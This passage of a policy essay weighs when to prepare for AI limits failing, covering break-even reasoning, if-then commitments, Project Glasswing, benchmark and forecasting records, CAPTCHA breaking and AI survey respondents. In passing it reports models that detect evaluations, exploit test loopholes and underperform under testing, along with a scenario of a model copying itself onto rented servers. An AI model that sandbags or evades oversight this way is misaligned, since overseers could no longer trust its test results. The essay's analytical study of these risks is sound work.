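A cheap step can also make it safer to postpone a costly one. Suppose s is 50% because the teacher would need most of a term to write an exam and get it approved. She should then prepare now, at an expected loss of 7. But suppose having an approved exam ready would let her switch within a week, and this cut s to 20%. She could then get the exam ready, which adds 0.2 to her loss, and wait. Her expected loss would be 6.36, lower than if she prepared now or waited without the exam. The exam would be worth writing for this purpose alone if it lowered s to below a third.

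For the official worried about AI-designed pathogens, testing models cost $100 million and prevented a tenth of a $10 trillion loss. If he puts the chance of the danger at 1%, he should start testing now unless he is about 99% sure of getting enough notice. He could hardly be that sure without testing, which is one of the main ways he would get notice. Halting the research had a break-even probability of 20% with the same loss, so at 1% he should plan for a halt but not order one. He should reconsider if test results raise his estimate towards 20%.

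### Steps worth taking anyway

A no-regret measure is worth taking whether or not the limit falls, so a false alarm causes no net loss. Sarma and colleagues suggest three candidates for governments: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. These strengthen institutions without depending on a particular kind of AI, so they should stay useful if the technology changes direction. Some are not quite free of regret, though. Staff who spend ten years testing for an ability that never appears could have done other work, so their salaries still belong in C.

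Resilience fits the name better, because AI doesn't need any new ability to cause damage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), lists harm that existing systems have done, including AI agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good their safety devices. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and argues that a country that absorbs them well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, because the more resilient country would lose less of AI's benefits to damage. His scenarios are hypothetical and don't address who within a country gains and who loses. But his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so people who trust the claimed limits can accept it too.

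In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to identify such measures systematically. They object to the usual method, in which a government ranks threats by likelihood and severity and prepares for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans for it did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. Britain's main security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. Official planning could therefore omit the risk that a claimed AI limit will fail, merely because most people expect the limit to hold for more than two years.

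One proposal is to ask what a state would need to be able to do in many different crises. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. An official can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down, without estimating how likely the event is. Mengesha and colleagues built scenarios for four kinds of crisis: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and extreme concentration of power. They then rated government capabilities by whether each would be usable in time, how much it would help, and what harm it might do to others.

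In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules a government might use to set priorities. If further study confirms this, ministers could start work on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The researchers consider the ranking tentative because they did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. When they counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome without serious side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the power to contain a deployed AI system qualified in 32%. A government that funded only broadly useful, no-regret measures could therefore be well coordinated but unable to contain a deployed system.

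### Agreeing on the signal beforehand

Costly steps need a signal, but Yudkowsky objected that AI has no fire alarm, because people can always argue about what a sign means. If-then commitments are meant to settle that argument in advance. Each is a promise to take a stated protective step once a stated capability is observed. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show its model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it will withhold the model until it has safeguards that prevent this. Mengesha and colleagues note that such a promise fixes who will act, and how, without anyone having to predict when.

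According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Several developers also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, rather than waiting for proof that they would.

The value of s depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review, distinguished early-warning schemes, which trigger a protective measure when new evidence of risk appears, from schemes that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. If nobody runs a good test, an early-warning scheme does nothing, whereas a requirement for evidence of safety keeps the model off the market. The requirement therefore misses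 fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so it suits abilities for which a miss would be far worse than a delay.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks designed to resist them for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance once they are reached. Yet they recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. If one occurred, officials would revise their assumptions but would not be committed to any particular response.

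This is more flexible, but it again requires some officials to persuade others that it is time to act. It seems sensible to choose between an automatic trigger and officials' judgment based on the size of the step. An automatic trigger can safely delay a product by a month or alert an agency, because a mistake is easy to undo. Few governments would let a test score alone impose a worldwide halt, so a promise to do so would not be credible.

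Sarma and colleagues also match the signal to the type of policy. Security measures depend on what a model can do in tests, while help for displaced workers depends on job losses and wages.

### Missed signals and broken promises

A plan to act on a signal works only if the test detects the ability, the people who promised to act keep their word, and they finish in time. If these conditions are independent and have chances of 90%, 80% and 80%, the plan succeeds 58% of the time. That makes s about 42%, above the teacher's threshold of 37.5%, so she should still prepare now, even though each condition is fairly likely to hold.

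Tests can miss an ability that a model has. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, and that in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. The test itself may therefore cause an apparent limit. Instead of testing capabilities, some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But a growing share of recent progress has come from refining models after their initial training and letting them compute for longer when they answer, so a model below the threshold may still have the ability the rule was meant to catch. Good test scores also often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

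A promise of restraint is hardest to keep once it becomes expensive. Mengesha and colleagues write that commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces it. Developers also publish different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change can be defended under the break-even rule, because a pause by one company may prevent little harm when rivals are level. Bostrom considered a pause least dangerous when the leader uses its own head start for it. But anyone who relied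 on the original pledge to estimate s now has to estimate s again. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is when developers have most reason to cut corners on safety.

Governments can make such promises binding. But Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A law begun only after the signal is therefore likely to arrive too late. Legislators could pass it in advance and write the trigger into it.

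### Project Glasswing and the time it bought

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. On 7 April it announced a plan to give defenders a head start, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The plan drew on both sides of the dispute over nonproliferation by combining restricted access with stronger defences.

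The head start would not last long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

Some of the early results were good. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The developers fixed both. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. It also reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing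 the model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The figures include both minor and serious flaws.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
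|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed duplicate reports from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic also thinks it misses some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count installations.

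Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 of the reported flaws a month. At that rate, patching the rest would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more, but Anthropic had predicted that rivals would catch up within a year. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. Companies that fix their own code did better. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the help of a weaker model already on general sale.

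Schneier on Security's blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use them before users have installed the fixes. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the record. The security firms it hired have confirmed as real 94% of the findings they reviewed, though by November they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total.

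Schneier on Security also denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws. If that is right, attackers could already have found the same flaws with other models, and the head start was shorter than Anthropic believed or did not exist. The patches would still be useful, since they stop every attacker from using the flaws, but they would be weaker evidence of what restricting access to a model can achieve.

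Anthropic says the difficulty now lies in checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them, and by June it planned to shift its support towards that work. The $4 million it had given to open-source security organisations was small beside the $100 million in credits. Paying more people to maintain widely used software would have been a sensible precaution years earlier, even though nobody could have predicted this model then, because ordinary attackers were already exploiting the same kinds of flaws. More people would also have been available to write patches when the reports began to arrive.

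## How often limits fall, and with how much notice

People who disagree about preparing for AI often assume different values for p, the chance that a limit falls within the planning period, and s, the chance that there is too little notice when one falls. Some recent limits fell within months of someone measuring them. Others have held, or have fallen in tests with little effect outside them.

### Limits that fell quickly

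Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, give the clearest dates. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar computer games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* as revised in April. In July the foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

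Before the launch, ARC Prize had also guessed that people would remain more efficient than AI systems, which might solve a game but need far more moves to learn it. About six months later, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels when it used software that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, fixed errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. Some early failures may therefore have been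 right answers marked wrong because the official answer was wrong. But if Tier 4 had errors at the same rate as FrontierMath overall, they could explain less than half of the rise.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimates the length of computer security tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. Models would take two years to get from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks if the length doubled every eight months, and 14 months if it doubled every 4.7 months.

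AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new trend, and it had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a similar acceleration, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

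### What forecasters expected

The 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticised also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%. Someone with the history teacher's break-even probability of 4% would have had reason to prepare if they relied on the specialists' forecast, but not if they relied on the superforecasters'.

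These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because forecasters who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all of them. The olympiad result also owed something to luck, since the same systems might have missed the gold medal with a different set of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth, which they failed to solve, was much harder.

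Later forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the article that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. The forecast was therefore off by only a few problems, although the gap looked like four years of progress.

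Forecasters who expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
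| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did worse on events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

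### Limits that have held so far

Automatic scoring leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which question is worth asking and when to abandon an idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills by giving an agent the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors for each question. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference submission. The two versions scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

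The agents handled all the engineering, including debugging their own computing environment and running hundreds of experiments. But they tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

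The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the study's authors, and the paper discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the team did record predictions from 12 collaborators beforehand. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. However, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, and they did not. The study therefore supports one claimed limit and is evidence against another that most of the collaborators had believed.

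Business use of AI has grown more slowly than benchmark scores. On the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. A government worried about job losses has more time than the scores alone suggest, though adoption could speed up.

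Many experts also think general AI is decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The definition is demanding because the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

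Ignoring the years before 2040 is unsafe even with a median of 2050. The same experts give a 25% chance that the date comes by 2039, again assuming that it comes before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly one chance in five, far above a break-even probability of 4%. Such medians also change a good deal. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Changing the wording alone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

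### Why the record does not give p

Benchmarks are a selected sample of claimed limits, so the share that have fallen is a poor estimate of p. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years. But designers choose tasks that somebody can solve and that they can score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes an earlier version of the games test in which at least two members of the public had solved each task. Designers also leave out what AI can already do, so a new benchmark consists largely of tasks that people can do but AI can't yet. The record therefore leaves out claimed limits on things that no person can do or that nobody knows how to score.

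Selective memory also distorts estimates of how often limits fall. Suppose experts make 1,000 claims about what AI cannot do, and 50 turn out to be wrong. If people repeat 40 of the wrong claims and only 10 of the correct ones, 80% of the well-known claims will be wrong, even though only 5% of all the claims were. Rutherford's remark about atomic power is an example of a claim that people remember because it was wrong.

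The 2022 tournament is more useful here because its organisers fixed the questions in advance. Its forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Someone who assumes a limit will hold should therefore first check whether performance is already rising.

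Even if the p for a benchmark were accurate, most decisions would depend on a different p. AISI tests attacks on simulated networks that have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of mid-2025 language models as aids to laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak. Models have improved since then, so the trial is weaker evidence about current models.

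A low score can also understate what a system can do. In July 2026, OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at the games once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with similar help. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW warns against comparing that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up, and admits that its own coverage had made this comparison.

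Faulty tests can have the same effect. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the software test in the table above, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That would limit a fair score to roughly 84%, so the forecasters' 88% may have been out of reach however good the models became.

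### How much notice there has been

For computer security, AISI has measured something close to notice, which is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards.

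The ability also becomes cheaper to use over that time. On tasks that both models solved reliably, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The estimate is based on few models, and AISI does not know whether open models will match the latest jump as quickly. Notice may also be shorter than the gap, because someone can misuse a closed model before an open one catches up.

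A few months' notice is enough only for those who can prepare in that time. A company that can secure its systems in six weeks may reasonably wait for a sign, but a legislature that needs two years should set s close to 1 for this kind of threat, so it has little to gain by waiting.

The sign that a limit has fallen can also come later than planners expect. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters predicted when a language model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median prediction was after 2030, but when the researchers then ran the comparison, they found that models had already done it. OpenAI's o3 was one of those models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy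 of safeguards*.

The median specialist had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including this one. A government planning to reconsider its defences in 2030 would still have been using the lower figure when the specialists' view was already closer to the higher one, and there was a sign of the change only because somebody ran the test.

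Testers who check only new releases may also miss signs that a limit is falling. No model completed AISI's harder simulated attack until a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A trigger set at an intermediate score may give little notice. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 30% to 63% in less than six weeks.

### Judging a single claim

Someone assessing a limit can first ask what kind it is. A few limits are mathematical. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. For such a limit p is zero, but the proof covers only the exact statement. A program that cannot answer for every program may still answer for all the ones an attacker cares about.

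Practical limits depend on something scarce, such as energy, skilled hands or access to a building. Outside AI, carbon capture is an example: the machines work but remove little carbon. For these limits, the price and supply of the scarce thing are usually better guides than a test score. Even if a model can describe how to make a pathogen, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so p for the harm can stay low after p for the knowledge has risen.

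Other limits are merely current, meaning systems fail today but nobody has identified a lasting obstacle. The ARC-AGI-3 games and the history essay were of this kind. The relevant evidence is how fast performance is rising and whether more time or better tools eliminate the failure.

It also matters whether anyone is paying to remove the limit. ARC Prize paid $37,500 in prizes for the leading open-source attempts at its games by the end of June 2026, and AI companies spend far more on programming and mathematics. But a limit can fall without anyone working on it specifically. Companies were already paying to develop AI that writes, so nobody had to pay separately for AI that writes school history essays.

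On this test, the claim that AI agents cannot do original research seems to describe only a current limit. Kirgis and colleagues found no permanent obstacle, and the leading companies want to remove the limit. The AI reviewers in the study repeatedly rejected drafts and noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. If they can also recognise good papers, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers in the study were bad, so the AI reviewers may reject everything. The limit was real for the models tested in mid-2026, but it would be rash to rely on it for five years.

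A p below a few per cent over two years seems hard to defend for a merely current limit on a task that computers can score and companies are paying to master. The teacher in 2020 could have reached that conclusion without a precise forecast, and with a break-even probability of 4% she should probably have prepared. The record supports much lower figures when harm also requires scarce materials, physical skill or the cooperation of large institutions.

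### Recording claims in advance

Better values of p would come from a public register of claims about what AI would not do, each with a date and a probability. If 200 claims each gave the limit a 5% chance of falling, about 10 limits should fall. If 40 did, readers would know to distrust the next such claim. The register would have to include every claim, so that limits that held were counted too. It could also record when the first sign appeared and when harm followed, to help estimate s.

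Each entry would need to specify the test conditions. For example, the claim "No system will score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026" was false if Astra could use the software that preserved its reasoning, but Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, which was consistent with the claim. Entries about harm would need an event outside the laboratory, such as an attack on a defended network.

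A register would help less with disputes about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so identifying the best short-term forecasters could not settle those disputes. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. Claims about the next year or two would be scored much sooner, and most schools and companies plan about that far ahead.

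## What it has cost to be unprepared

The break-even rule also requires a value for L, the loss from being unprepared. The best evidence comes from cases where people relied on an AI limit that later stopped holding. Websites assumed programs could not recognise objects in photographs, survey researchers assumed a coherent answer came from a person, and AI developers assumed models under test could not affect anyone outside the test. All three assumptions have failed, and most of the known damage is repairable.

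### CAPTCHAs

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues use this episode in their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA* to show why websites need a test that a computer can set and mark, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Yahoo was already using one of their designs, which asked users to retype a distorted word, to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts a minute.

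They accept that nobody can prove that no program could pass such a test, because the human brain passes it and is, on a mechanistic view, a program itself. They therefore base each test on a problem that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard, and require that any program that beats the test could also be used to solve the problem. If the problem is useful, they argue, both possible outcomes are useful too, because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and AI research has advanced. They thought the second outcome likely in the long run, since most AI problems that researchers had stated precisely and publicised had eventually been solved.

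This is a good reason to build tests on useful problems, but it doesn't reduce the need to prepare for the tests to fail. Society gains from a broken test whether or not the websites have prepared, so the gain lowers the expected loss equally in both cases and doesn't affect the comparison. The gain also goes mainly to people who develop or use image recognition, while the websites have to deal with the fake accounts.

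Von Ahn and colleagues had a stronger reason not to worry. A visitor must answer a CAPTCHA within a short time, so a program written next year can't undo the protection the test gave last year. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades, but a website can switch to a new test. It can also require visitors to pass the test twice in a row. If the best program passes 10% of the time, it will pass both only 1% of the time.

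Both remedies work only if people do much better than programs, and that gap narrowed. By 2014, according to a course page from Rutgers University, Google's software could read the distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. That year Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to tick a box and asks those who seem suspicious to pick out every bus, for example, in a grid of photographs. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of more than 3,600 people, most of them students, found that they passed the photograph puzzles 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a program that other researchers had published. At those rates, requiring two puzzles in a row would stop 28% of the program's attempts but also 14% of people's.

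In 2016, researchers solved reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles with 70.78% accuracy. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported 100%. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement, because the 2024 program could keep trying until it passed, and its median run took 9 or 13 puzzles depending on the set-up, though people needed about as many. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) found a similarly large difference between solving one puzzle and passing a whole session. Its free software, running on an ordinary laptop, solved only 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of another, but passed 92.6% of 500 sessions.

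It was a poor choice to rely for long on AI being unable to solve these puzzles. More than three-quarters of the 1,000 puzzles that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected involved bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles or cars, and Plesner and colleagues point out that dozens of companies were developing cars that had to recognise the same things.

Switching to a new type of puzzle has become less effective too. Earlier solvers had to learn each type separately, so a supplier could easily defeat them by changing the type. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, August 2025) describes a general solver that passed 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types without adapting to any of them. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues suggested the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a promising source of new tests, because the best programs then solved 31% of its puzzles and people solved 80%. In July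 2026 ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% on them.

Some puzzle types were still hard for models in late 2025. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 18 types. All seven failed at five of them: clicking objects in a given order, placing a dot at an exact spot, marking out an area, adding up dice, and selecting the right patches of an image. The models often described the right place and then clicked just outside it. A sixth type, rotating an object to match another, looked equally safe until GPT-5 was shown two worked examples and its success rate rose from 0% to 50%. Wang and colleagues advise websites to keep retesting their puzzles against new models, and stronger models have appeared since.

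Nobody seems to have counted the fake accounts that exist only because AI learned to solve CAPTCHAs. The number may be modest, because attackers could already pay people to solve them for 0.5 to 2 cents each, according to earlier measurements that Wang and colleagues cite. At those prices, a million solutions cost $5,000 to $20,000. The general solver of 2025 cost 2.4 cents a puzzle, which is more than a person charged. AI's new ability therefore removed a small fee from each attack, though a small fee can be enough to deter spammers who earn very little from each account.

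The better-documented loss is visitors' time. *Dazed & Confused* informally estimates it at 819 million hours by 2023, with 497 million spent on the old distorted text and 322 million on reCAPTCHA v2, assuming 100 million tests a day. Only one in five v2 sessions included a photograph puzzle, but at the study's average of 10.4 seconds, those puzzles alone would have taken about 21 million hours a year, long after researchers had shown that a program could solve most of them. Not all of that time was wasted, since the puzzles still stopped crude programs. In terms of the break-even rule, people continued to incur C while e shrank. Websites had little reason to drop the puzzles, which were easy to set up and used visitors' time rather than their own.

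Google had begun to prepare better defences. From 2014 reCAPTCHA v2 also examined cookies and browsing history, and version 3, released in 2018, dropped the puzzles and scored visitors on their behaviour. These background checks did more against Plesner's program than the photo puzzles did. In one series of runs the program passed 20 times, then the system kept setting new puzzles until the researchers gave up at about 200. Plesner told Live Science, in *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, that many of the safety measures depended on how one solved the puzzle rather than on whether one could.

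The harm from this preparation is mostly lost privacy, but it also excludes some people. A visitor with little browsing history may look like a program, so many websites let such visitors prove they are human by solving a photograph puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call that fallback the weakest link in the defence. The behavioural checks may not last either, since OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent passed one in 2025 without solving a puzzle, according to the Rutgers University page.

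### Online surveys

Researchers in psychology, economics and politics often pay strangers to answer questions online. They screen out careless people and simple programs with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, and they have assumed that coherent answers come from a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that this assumption is no longer safe. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent from an ordinary commercial model and a prompt of about 500 words. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials.

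The model also gave answers consistent with an assigned persona. For each survey, it received an age, income, education and home state, and it retained its earlier answers. It named 95.5% of state capitals correctly when its persona had a postgraduate degree and 30% when its persona had not finished high school. When a question told people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

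Westwood also showed that someone could instruct such a respondent to favour one side in a poll. The damage would depend on the share of answers that came from AI. Suppose real voters are evenly split and every AI respondent backs the same candidate. If 1% of the answers come from AI, the candidate's share rises from 50% to 50.5%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary sampling error. If 16% do, it rises to 58%. Westwood could not tell from his experiment which share of AI answers is closer to reality, and he acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure.

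The largest attempt to find one is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint that tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11 to 16% of respondents as automated on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an old marketplace for small online jobs, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences between platforms in how carefully real people answered harmed the data several times more than AI did.

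Prolific, a company that supplies respondents, funded the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026). Westwood declined an invitation to take part. He objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not given them its detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is a good result against five known systems, but it doesn't show how well the tool would detect one designed to evade it.

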